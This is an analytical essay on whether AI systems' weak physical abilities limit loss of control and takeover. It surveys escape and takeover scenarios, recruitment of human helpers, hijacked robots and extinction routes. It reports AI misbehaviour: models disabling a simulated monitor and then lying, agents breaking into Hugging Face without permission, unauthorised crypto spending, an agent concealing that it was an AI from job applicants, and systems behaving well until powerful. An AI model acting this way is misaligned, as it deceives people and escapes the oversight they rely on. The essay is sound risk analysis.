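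Yudkowsky and Soares think that software holds robots back more than hardware does. If so, a sufficiently capable AI system could supply the missing skill itself. It would still have to take control of the robots by hacking or by deceiving their operators, unless an AI company had already put it in charge of a fleet. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of Bostrom's chapter, also mentions hijacking military robots. This route requires many capable robots to exist already. It also assumes that general intelligence would overcome the difficulty that Moravec described, but current AI systems do not yet have a mechanic's manual skill, despite their strengths in mathematics and programming.

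With new technology, an AI system might need hardly any robots or helpers. Bostrom had in mind research that leads to military force and surveillance. Yudkowsky and Soares find it plausible that a superintelligence would need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. This scenario requires the fewest physical resources but relies most on the system's intelligence, because the assistants would have to make something that no human scientist could yet design. Carlsmith was more cautious, pointing out that some research needs laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and that a computer chip factory costs billions of dollars.

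### Acting through other people's hands

Defenders of this view often compare AI systems with people whose power does not come from their own physical strength. *Memetic Judo #2*, a collection of such arguments, credits Karl von Wendt with the argument that if an AI could not significantly change the world without a body, neither could a human dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares mention crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

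Dictators and crime bosses can cause a great deal of physical work without doing any themselves, but they have more than intelligence and a means of communication. Soldiers obey a dictator partly because they expect other soldiers to obey and to punish anyone who refuses. The dictator also has courts and police to enforce his orders and a payroll to reward those who carry them out. A crime boss in prison usually has lieutenants outside who knew him before his arrest and who can hurt people. An AI system that had just escaped onto a rented server would have none of this. It could not own property or sue someone who took its money and did nothing, and people who found out what it was might report it.

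Fraudsters are a closer comparison, because they also have no lawful claim on their victims' help. They pose as a bank or an employer to use its authority. An AI system could do the same, and Carlsmith mentions impersonating people and hiding behind a shell company. This might work well for getting somebody to post a parcel or reveal a password, but it is less likely to keep thousands of people working for years, since more of them would have time to check. An AI system that had been given real authority by a company or government would not need a disguise. Its instructions would arrive through the usual channels, and people would trust them and have legal grounds to follow them until somebody realised that something was wrong.

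Holden Karnofsky, in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, makes a comparison that relies less on social position. He asks the reader to imagine a huge and rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that people should worry about them, and so should also worry about a large set of AI systems without bodies. His argument does not require superintelligence, because human-level systems could be dangerous through their numbers and resources. But unlike the humans on the other planet, who have their own power stations, the AI systems would run on computers on Earth, in buildings that people can enter.

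### Experiments, materials and rivals

Even a very intelligent system might not be very powerful. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had noted that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over the world. Davis replied that brain size had earlier increased much more in our animal ancestors, without any such effect. Bostrom expects a supercomputer's relation to people to be like that of people to mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like that of an elephant to a mouse.

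There are also more practical limits. A clever design for a drug or a machine may fail in testing, and experiments take time. Factories need materials and leave visible traces. Rivals, including other AI systems, can interfere. Carlsmith accepts these limits and notes that outperforming the best individual worker does not mean outperforming a large organisation with good technology, and that people would probably catch and correct many attempts to seize power. Partly for these reasons, in 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at only about 5%, though he raised it to more than 10% the following year. Bostrom had allowed that an agent facing equally powerful competitors, or lacking easy ways to gather resources, might not find expansion worthwhile.

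The usual reply is that an AI system could start with the human economy, so it would not need unlimited power or have to build everything from nothing. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI progress, described how this might happen. In his scenario, a company with superintelligent AI pays millions of people to build things for it. Many have no training, so the AI watches through their phones and tells them where each part goes. The company also buys car factories and converts them to make robots for mining, construction and manufacturing, and these robots build more factories. Kokotajlo conceded that producing enough robots would be more of a bottleneck than learning to control them, but he expected the transformation to go about five times as fast as American industry's conversion to war production in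 the Second World War.

That figure is a guess about systems that do not exist, and so is his suggestion that a robot economy might eventually double in size every few weeks, as grass does. Grass is evidence that physics allows such growth in living things, but it is little help in estimating how long it would take to design machines that could match it. Researchers could test the first stage now by having AI systems coach untrained people through factory or laboratory work and comparing those people's performance with that of experts.

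The scenario also depends on people's cooperation. The company has bought the factories and hired the workers openly, presumably expecting to profit. An AI system in hiding could hardly do the same, since somebody would ask who had ordered a car plant to switch to making robots. The objection about delay is therefore much stronger against an escaped system than against one that people have deliberately put to work.

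An AI system might not need to escape early. Carlsmith suggested that a system with long-term goals could behave well long after its release, until the balance of risks changed. It would have to avoid detection throughout, and Skorburg doubts that unreliable systems could sustain such a long effort. If it succeeded, people would do the slow work of building the robots and factories before they saw any reason to stop.

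## The views that present limits only delay the danger, or are beside the point

Many researchers don't think AI's weaknesses make loss of control implausible, but they also don't think a sufficiently clever system could simply work around them. Some think these weaknesses affect when loss of control becomes possible and how severe it could be. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think safety depends less on what AI systems can do than on what people let them do. Others fear that people could lose control without any AI system escaping.

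### Limits that affect timing and severity

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". One reason was that agents could not work alone for long enough. They failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They were also bad at keeping themselves running. For example, a system may have to pass a cloud company's identity checks to put a copy of itself on rented computers, and the models researchers had tested could not reliably pass them.

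Models had undermined oversight, but mostly in laboratories, and they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. To really escape, a model would have to combine several such abilities over a long period while people tried to stop it. Bengio and colleagues judged this to be beyond current systems.

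This verdict leaves open how long the limits will last. Bengio and colleagues noted that the length of task AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, agents that can manage only an eighth of the length needed for loss of control would reach it in 21 months. But nobody knows what that length is, so the trend does not provide a date. They thought the evidence was too thin to show whether today's abilities would grow into a danger, but they also thought that preparing for one might take a long time.

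The order in which abilities arrive also affects how severe a loss of control could be. An agent that can break into a hospital's network but cannot copy itself elsewhere might cause bounded loss of control, which people could end by switching off the computers it runs on. Strict loss of control would require an AI system that could survive such a shutdown.

In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) repeated the verdict in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. They wrote that evidence for the relevant abilities was growing but that the abilities were still insufficient. Their verdict is not really independent, because they cited the *International AI Safety Report* for it and Yoshua Bengio helped to lead both projects. They also discussed newer experiments, including some on self-copying and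 resistance to shutdown, which they treated as early evidence about individual abilities.

They also worried that people might release highly autonomous agents on purpose. Some agents could already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs, and the Singapore document mentions fears of "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

Both verdicts are now somewhat dated. The February report's chart of self-copying skills covered GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which much stronger models have since replaced. The Singapore contributors met in May, before the public knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the incident combined a harmful goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, stressed that this had happened "in a real system,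 not a laboratory".

Still, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) pointed out that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers. Their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on machines the company controlled. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can reach networks they have no permission to enter, but not that they can survive a determined attempt to switch them off. The panel refused to treat uncertainty about a severe loss of control as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

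### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They call AI "normal" in the sense that it is like electricity or the internet, which transformed society, but gradually and under human direction.

They argue that talk of "intelligence" confuses capability with power. Capability is what a system can do, and power is the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools have given them enough power to alter the climate. A system can also be very capable and have little power. An AI system might know how to run an electrical grid better than the engineers, but if it can only read data and send them advice, it cannot black out a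 city.

In the scenario that worries people, AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and that power leads to loss of control. People who expect superintelligence tend to think that nobody can keep very capable systems from becoming powerful, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making AI systems' goals and behaviour match what people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

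Many of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor propose are old. Under the cybersecurity principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and designers can make its actions reversible. They do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would probably start approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win the business.

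Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In one test, a model tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so the test shows little about whether an AI system could recruit people for something dangerous. If they are right, an AI system would find it harder to get physical work done through other people.

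Slow adoption matters to them because it limits how quickly people hand over power. After a method is invented, companies must still turn it into products and organisations must change how they work. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers could not safely let them learn from mistakes on busy roads.

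Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to notice dangerous systems during this long process. Suppose somebody tells a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it tries to steal them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

A system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass such a trial. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", because developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch it. That seems too confident. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues described tests by Apollo Research in which a version of Anthropic's Claude often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that its results could not reliably show whether the model was aligned.

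### Adoption by the boldest, and access without permission

Narayanan and Kapoor observed that institutions still mostly used decades-old statistical methods to predict things like crime or child maltreatment. The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that individuals had not waited for their institutions. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

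The AI Futures Project also thinks the only adopters that matter much are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It expects AI companies to use AI to improve AI, and thinks the results will make predictions based on earlier technologies irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor think it more likely that AI will gradually take over more of this research, and they left military AI out of their analysis. The two sides are closer on physical work. The AI Futures Project concedes that building robots and refitting factories will be harder, though it thinks AI could help overcome the obstacles.

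The figures on doctors and lawyers show how many people consult AI, not how much power they give it. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still writes the prescription. The spread of agents is better evidence, because agents can act. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, companies released many more agents in 2025 and gave them more autonomy. Users can now let an agent control a whole computer, often with access to their email and private files. But the same document describes doubts about reliability and security as a barrier to adoption. So some people are handing over access quickly while others hold back, and most people's caution will not help much if one careless user's agent can harm everyone else.

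The break-in at Hugging Face raised a different problem. Nobody had adopted those agents, which OpenAI was still evaluating, and they took access that nobody had given them. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They were discussing people who misuse AI, but the same applies to an agent that can hack, which can use that ability to gain power unless the defences are good enough to stop it.

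In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept part of this criticism. They say they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity. They still think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that companies would do more good by spending extra money on controlling agents than on aligning them. But they warn that the problem of controlling more capable agents remains unsolved.

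They also think the incidents support their expectation that danger will grow gradually and visibly. The agents' behaviour caused a public outcry while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This shows that warnings can come early, but it is weak evidence that they always will, since nobody would have heard about agents that hid their actions well.

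None of this depends on robots being clumsy, and Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox is a good guide to which tasks will be hard for AI. In his and Kapoor's terms, a robot is another source of power that people can give an AI system or withhold from it.

### Losing control without an escape

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start from the fact that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to function. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to keep them reasonably content. A company needs workers, who can resign. If AI took over most of this work, people could lose their influence in roughly the following way:

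1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at a growing share of an institution's work.
2. Competition pushes institutions to use them, because those that refuse fall behind.
3. Each institution depends less on people, so it has less reason to respond to what they want.
4. Changes in one part of society reinforce changes in another. For example, companies that need few workers can use their wealth to influence governments, which come to rely on taxes from those companies instead of taxes on wages.
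5. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process, even if they still vote and own things.

This would be a passive loss of control. It would not require any AI system to escape, hack or deceive, or any single system to have every ability. One system could approve loans, another could draft regulations and a third could write the news, each with permission and doing its job well. Even unreliable AI could contribute, since an institution could use it for the tasks it does well and keep people for the rest.

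So far there is more evidence that people defer to AI than that institutions have stopped needing people. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment, although other studies found fewer young workers in the most exposed jobs. These results mostly predate the recent spread of capable agents.

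Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge because more of their work will be specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Something similar happened in factories, where many workers now monitor machines. They also argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. This gives companies a reason to control AI when its mistakes cost them money, but not when it serves them well at other people's expense. Narayanan and Kapoor take such harms seriously but think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they added that they should have made it clearer that society's ability to withstand and adapt to harm matters for these diffuse risks too.

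The physical gap would probably slow this process. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could perform or assist with tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Many of the remaining jobs involve manual work, such as building houses. As long as institutions need manual workers, those workers can strike, and governments have a reason to listen to them. A country that regretted relying on AI would also still have people who could disconnect it, though they would need to know how to do the work the AI had taken over.

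But people can be needed without being in control. Many societies have depended on the labour of slaves or serfs who had almost no say in government. Workers gain influence when they can organise and refuse to work, but an employer could use AI to watch for signs of a strike. Decisions about credit, laws and news are also abstract work, so AI could take over many of them while people still laid bricks. AI's limits in physical work therefore do more to preserve workers' bargaining power than to keep people in charge of these decisions, and they help only while they last.

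### Where the positions part

The disagreements about what AI can do come down to five questions:

1. Does losing control require physical ability, or could an AI system rely on people and existing machines?
2. How large is the physical gap, and how fast is it closing? If robots will soon be able to maintain power stations and data centres, the need for human labour offers only temporary protection.
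3. How long and how reliably can agents work alone, and is that enough for a lasting takeover or only for a brief break-out?
4. Do agents have the specific abilities that escaping control would take, such as evading monitors and copying themselves to other computers? Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works only if people's defences can keep up with these abilities.
5. What do the limits of today's systems show about later ones, which may be built differently?

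## Does losing control require physical ability?

How much physical ability an AI system would need depends on how severe the loss of control is and how long it lasts. An AI system with no physical ability could cause a severe incident that people later stop. If it stayed out of control for years, its computers would need maintenance, but people could do that work. Only an AI system that outlived humanity would need machines that could do all the physical work.

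### An incident that people can stop

An AI system can lock a hospital out of its computers by acting only on machines that are already running. Those machines need to keep running only until the incident ends, so their long-term maintenance hardly matters. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 used no robots or human helpers. AI's lack of physical ability therefore does little to prevent bounded loss of control.

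Physical ability matters more for how a loss-of-control incident ends. People can walk into a building and cut the power, and an AI system without a body cannot physically stop them, but they have to know which building. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a massive cyberattack. At first nobody knew who was behind it. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's networks. The agents also controlled robots, drones and equipment that supplied water and power.

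Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. Many thought that current capabilities for responding would be insufficient, and that an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible once it had spread so far. This spread was a premise of the scenario, so the exercises are not evidence that agents could achieve it. But they do show that the ability to shut systems down is less useful when nobody knows which ones are responsible.

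### Lasting control over living people

If an AI system stayed out of control for years, its hardware would wear out. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, notes that the processors AI runs on last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, and power stations have many parts that can break. Robots cannot yet do most of this work, so people would have to do it.

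Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, wrote in early 2026 that AI systems might take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. On this view, an AI would not need a body as long as it kept control over the people doing physical work for it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on existential risks, argued in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that people who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. This is good evidence that taking control requires far less killing than causing extinction. But the German army had already invaded, and its soldiers then enforced the occupation for years. An AI system would need human supporters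 or armed robots to do the same.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how many human workers an AI system would need. They discussed a society in which people with no special training wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI system tells them what to do. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. A robot may do 99% of a task and still need a person for the last 1%, and these tasks are scattered around the world. If AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables.

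Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today. She thinks the number matters because an AI system that needed only a few thousand people could coerce them or find that many willing to help, which would be harder with tens of millions.

However, a large workforce is not a safeguard in itself. The miners and electricians who keep today's data centres running have never agreed on a common purpose, and many of them probably don't know their work supports AI. They would stop only if they found out something was wrong and could agree to act. Stopping would also harm people, since homes and hospitals use the same power stations as data centres. Lee hopes people would not accept orders from an AI system through an earpiece, but he thinks a society that worked this way would be possible in theory at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

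### Human extinction

In 2025 a physical scientist at RAND, Michael Vermeer, and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They did not ask whether an AI system would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explained their reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quoted the report's verdicts on three scenarios:

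- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction like this.
- **Engineered diseases.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone, but an AI system would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not rule this out.
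- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** A few hundred megatons of gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat, although it was unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

The team derived four requirements from these scenarios. An AI system would have to aim to cause extinction. It would have to control key cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment run by computers, such as chemical plants. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping while avoiding detection. It would also have to survive and operate without people to maintain it. Vermeer wrote that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

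AI's lack of physical ability most directly limits its ability to survive without people to maintain it. In the disease scenario, the power would probably go out as the workers died, leaving the AI system unable to pursue the survivors. But survival seems less necessary in the heating scenario, because the gases would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years even if no computer was still running. The Sociable's list of what AI would need in that scenario includes large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective, but not survival. So an AI system that could not outlive humanity might still be able to destroy it, if it could keep enough people working in the factories without their realising what the gases were for.

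The Existential Risk Observatory objected that an advanced AI system need not use any of the three methods RAND examined. It also argued that extinction could come long after people had lost control, by any means and at any speed. The first objection is fair, but nobody can test a claim about methods that no human has thought of. The second is a bigger problem for RAND's conclusion, because an AI system that already controlled society would have much less need to hide, and it could have people build the robots that would replace them.

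### Whether AI would spare the people it needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everybody on Earth falling dead within the same second. Heninger replied that killing everyone would also destroy the AI. People run the power stations and make the replacement chips, and much of what they know exists only in their heads, so the machines would soon stop without them.

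Heninger considered several ways around this. An AI system might work out how to do all the jobs itself, but it could not be confident of succeeding without practice. People would notice an AI system practising chip manufacture or running its own electricity grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It might instead persuade or enslave the engineers until it had learned their skills, but it would need nearly all the relevant experts, who live in many countries, and not just those who were easiest to convince.

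This is a good reason to doubt that an AI system that plans far ahead and understands its own situation would attack suddenly. It does not rule out less extreme outcomes. An AI system can lock up a hospital's computers without endangering its own power supply. In a lasting takeover, an AI system that depends on people would have a reason to keep them alive and working, but it could still deny them any say in anything.

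The argument also doesn't protect people from a system that misjudges its own interests. Agents already make odd mistakes about physical things. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent called Mona that managed the café and ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. An AI system could similarly misjudge whether it could run a power station. A system that confused would probably fail at anything as hard as the plans RAND studied, but AI systems' abilities are uneven, so one could be very good at biology or hacking and still misjudge how much maintenance its computers need.

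Heninger also accepts that his argument does not apply to a system without long-term goals. Such a system would have less reason to seek power. But he notes that some people kill others and then themselves, and says this problem is still worth considering for AI.

### When AI could maintain itself

Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for a set of AI systems, robots, power plants, mines and factories that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. Today's AI is nowhere near this. Self-sufficient AI would have to repair the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build more data centres. It would also need to control the necessary machinery already, because an AI system that could run a power station but had never been allowed to might not gain control of it before the power failed.

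Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years and more likely than not will arrive within ten. Lee puts the chance that it arrives within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never arrives.

They disagree partly about what makes humanoid robots so limited today. Cotra suspects that the robots' "brains" are the main problem. If she is right, better AI could make existing bodies much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind human ones, both in their hands and in their durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

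Lee's experience with simpler robots has made him cautious. Six years earlier he had seen Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back. He expects most companies to prefer a cheap specialised machine, with a person to carry parts to it and fix it when it breaks. That would automate most of the work but still leave AI dependent on people.

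The two also disagree about tacit knowledge, know-how that workers have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings keep one particular machine from failing.

Cotra answered that companies will train AI on much of this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that future AI systems may learn new tasks quickly by reading, experimenting and correcting their mistakes. Companies seem to have started this training. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*, one AI lab repairs people's plumbing, heating and air conditioning for free and records the work with wearable sensors to train robots. But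 leaking pipes are much more common than faults in one particular machine in a Taiwanese chip factory, so examples of them are easier to collect. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out that companies may also have less incentive to automate the many obscure suppliers further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of that work.

In an earlier attempt to estimate the difficulty, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo listed 21 technologies that AI would need, such as self-repair and the ability to obtain raw materials, and had language models rate how hard each would be. He concluded that full independence could take more than a century at the current level of technology, but much less with human help. The ratings are weak evidence because they came from 2024 language models. Yamakawa also observed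 that people could use AI's dependence on them as leverage, and might delay its independence to keep that advantage.

If Lee's forecast is correct, a careful, far-sighted AI system is unlikely to cause human extinction for decades. The forecast is less reassuring about a lasting takeover, because he expects AI to be able to run a society of willing human workers much sooner. Cotra wants people to take precautions before AI becomes self-sufficient.

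### How many robots, and how long they last

Lee thought that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots would take ten to twenty years. A simple calculation shows how much depends on durability. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year. After *n* years they have made

10,000 × (2^*n* − 1)

robots in total. If the robots never wear out, that is about 82 million after 13 years and 164 million after 14, so the number in use passes 100 million in the fourteenth year.

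Now suppose each robot lasts only a week. The working stock is then just one week's production, or

10,000 × 2^(*n* − 1) ÷ 52.

That comes to about 50 million in the nineteenth year and just over 100 million in the twentieth. Such poor durability adds only six years, because output that keeps doubling eventually makes up for almost any rate of loss. But factories would have to make about 5.2 billion robots in the twentieth year, nearly two for every three people alive.

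The starting figure of 10,000 humanoids a year is rough. Cotra chose it as an example after saying that companies were making "thousands or tens of thousands" of them. The date is not very sensitive to this figure. If robots never wore out, starting at 1,000 a year would move the date from the fourteenth year to the seventeenth, and starting at 50,000 would move it to the eleventh.

The doubling matters much more. It requires customers to keep buying, materials and factories to keep up, and growth to continue uninterrupted for two decades. Cotra pointed to solar panels and batteries as products with clear trends to extrapolate. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once mass production is under way, but doubted that humanoids had reached that stage. He also said that a robot that had to go back to the factory every week would not be economically viable. If so, few people would buy it, and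 output would stop doubling long before the twentieth year.

Repair would change the result. If every robot broke after a week and then spent a week in a workshop, half of them would be working at any time, and the number of working robots would pass 100 million in the fifteenth year. They would then need more than 100 million repairs a week. If people did these repairs, AI would still not be self-sufficient.

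The calculation also includes the number of robots but not what they can do. Even a hundred million robots could not do an electrician's work if they were unable to replace a cable.

### Agents that hire people

Paying people has the most direct evidence of the four routes to physical power described earlier. In 2025, Andon Labs, a company that looks for ways AI agents fail, began working with Anthropic on a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The agent in charge lost money and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In 2026, Andon Labs put another agent, Luna, in charge of opening a shop in San Francisco and running it at a profit. Luna had a $100,000 budget, a payment card and an internet connection.

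The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reported that Luna advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It also commissioned a muralist. Luna did not always mention that it was an AI unless somebody asked, because it judged that saying so in an advertisement would put off good applicants. So an agent can already recruit people for ordinary work, and some of them will accept without knowing that an AI will manage them.

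Luna was not a good manager. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront and lost the staff rota the day after opening. It wrote an attendance policy but forgot it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs had to tell it to look up its own rules before it recommended dismissing the employee. The shop had not made a profit by the time of the dismissal. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, so stronger agents may avoid some of these mistakes.

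The AI running the boutique also had a lot of human help. People at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that agents were running real businesses without human decision-makers, but that they did better in simpler operations. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes another Andon Labs agent, which received dozens of requests at once from journalists. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the deadline. This suggests that a single agent might struggle to direct a large workforce, though many copies could divide the work.

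RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people without a company like Andon Labs arranging everything. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid somebody to deliver more. But such cases are still unusual. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reported on an analysis of 779 listings on the site by Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Of these, 676 (87%) were labelled as posted by humans and 72 (9%) as posted by agents, though nobody can verify the labels. In one case, a human artist paid a person $70 to stand in a square in Budapest with a sign saying that an AI had hired them.

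RentAHuman seems to have plenty of willing workers. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles, while Semafor counted just over 11,000 job advertisements. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter who looked for work there soon after it opened earned nothing in two days. Pérez Colomé also found that someone in Porto had accepted €9 to walk in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it, although the listing gave no reason. This suggests that an AI system could get people to do small, harmless-looking parts of a larger plan without explaining the plan.

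An agent acting without permission would also need money. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal research model had used a cryptocurrency wallet without authorisation to pay for a software test, according to a news report quoted in *This is How AI Gets Physical* (Huffman, 2026). The tokens had little real value, and the model used them on a test network, not to pay anybody. None of these cases involved an escaped agent, and none of the people had to defy their government to keep working, so these cases are good evidence only about small errands and ordinary jobs.

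### Robots that people have already built

According to the first RAND study, an AI system would need generally capable robots before it could spread a disease without human help. A second study, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), warns that once such robots are common, millions of them might be "a software update away" from coming under an AI-enabled adversary's control.

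They reason that robots are cyber-physical systems, so whoever controls the software controls the body. Many robots of one model may share the same flaw, and an attacker who finds it could send instructions to all of them. The attacker might be a criminal, a foreign state or a rogue AI agent. They also count driverless cars and drones as robots. In their worst scenarios, hijacked vehicles block roads to emergency services while other machines attack infrastructure. They add that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, too few trained people might be left to restore services.

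This warning is about future machines. According to the paper, many problems remain before general-purpose robots become practical. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner cannot do much harm. Hijacked robots would also run out of power and break down, so on their own they are more likely to enable a severe but stoppable attack than a lasting takeover. But they could make a lasting takeover easier by guarding buildings or intimidating people who tried to stop working.

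Vermeer and colleagues propose giving each robot only the abilities its job requires. Manufacturers could limit a robot's speed and strength, leave out computers powerful enough to run an advanced AI model, and allow software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. They also want designers to favour specialised robots over general-purpose ones. Lee expects most companies to buy specialised robots anyway. Such robots would keep AI dependent on people for longer. But general-purpose robots would be more valuable to the economy, which gives companies and governments a reason to build them despite the risk.

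### What would settle the question

Cotra wants researchers to map everything needed to produce and run AI, including how many people, machines and power stations it takes to sustain millions of AI systems. They could then estimate how many workers could disappear without affecting the AI, and track how many are still needed over time. If the number needed fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, physical dependence would offer much less protection against a lasting takeover, even if AI never became fully self-sufficient.

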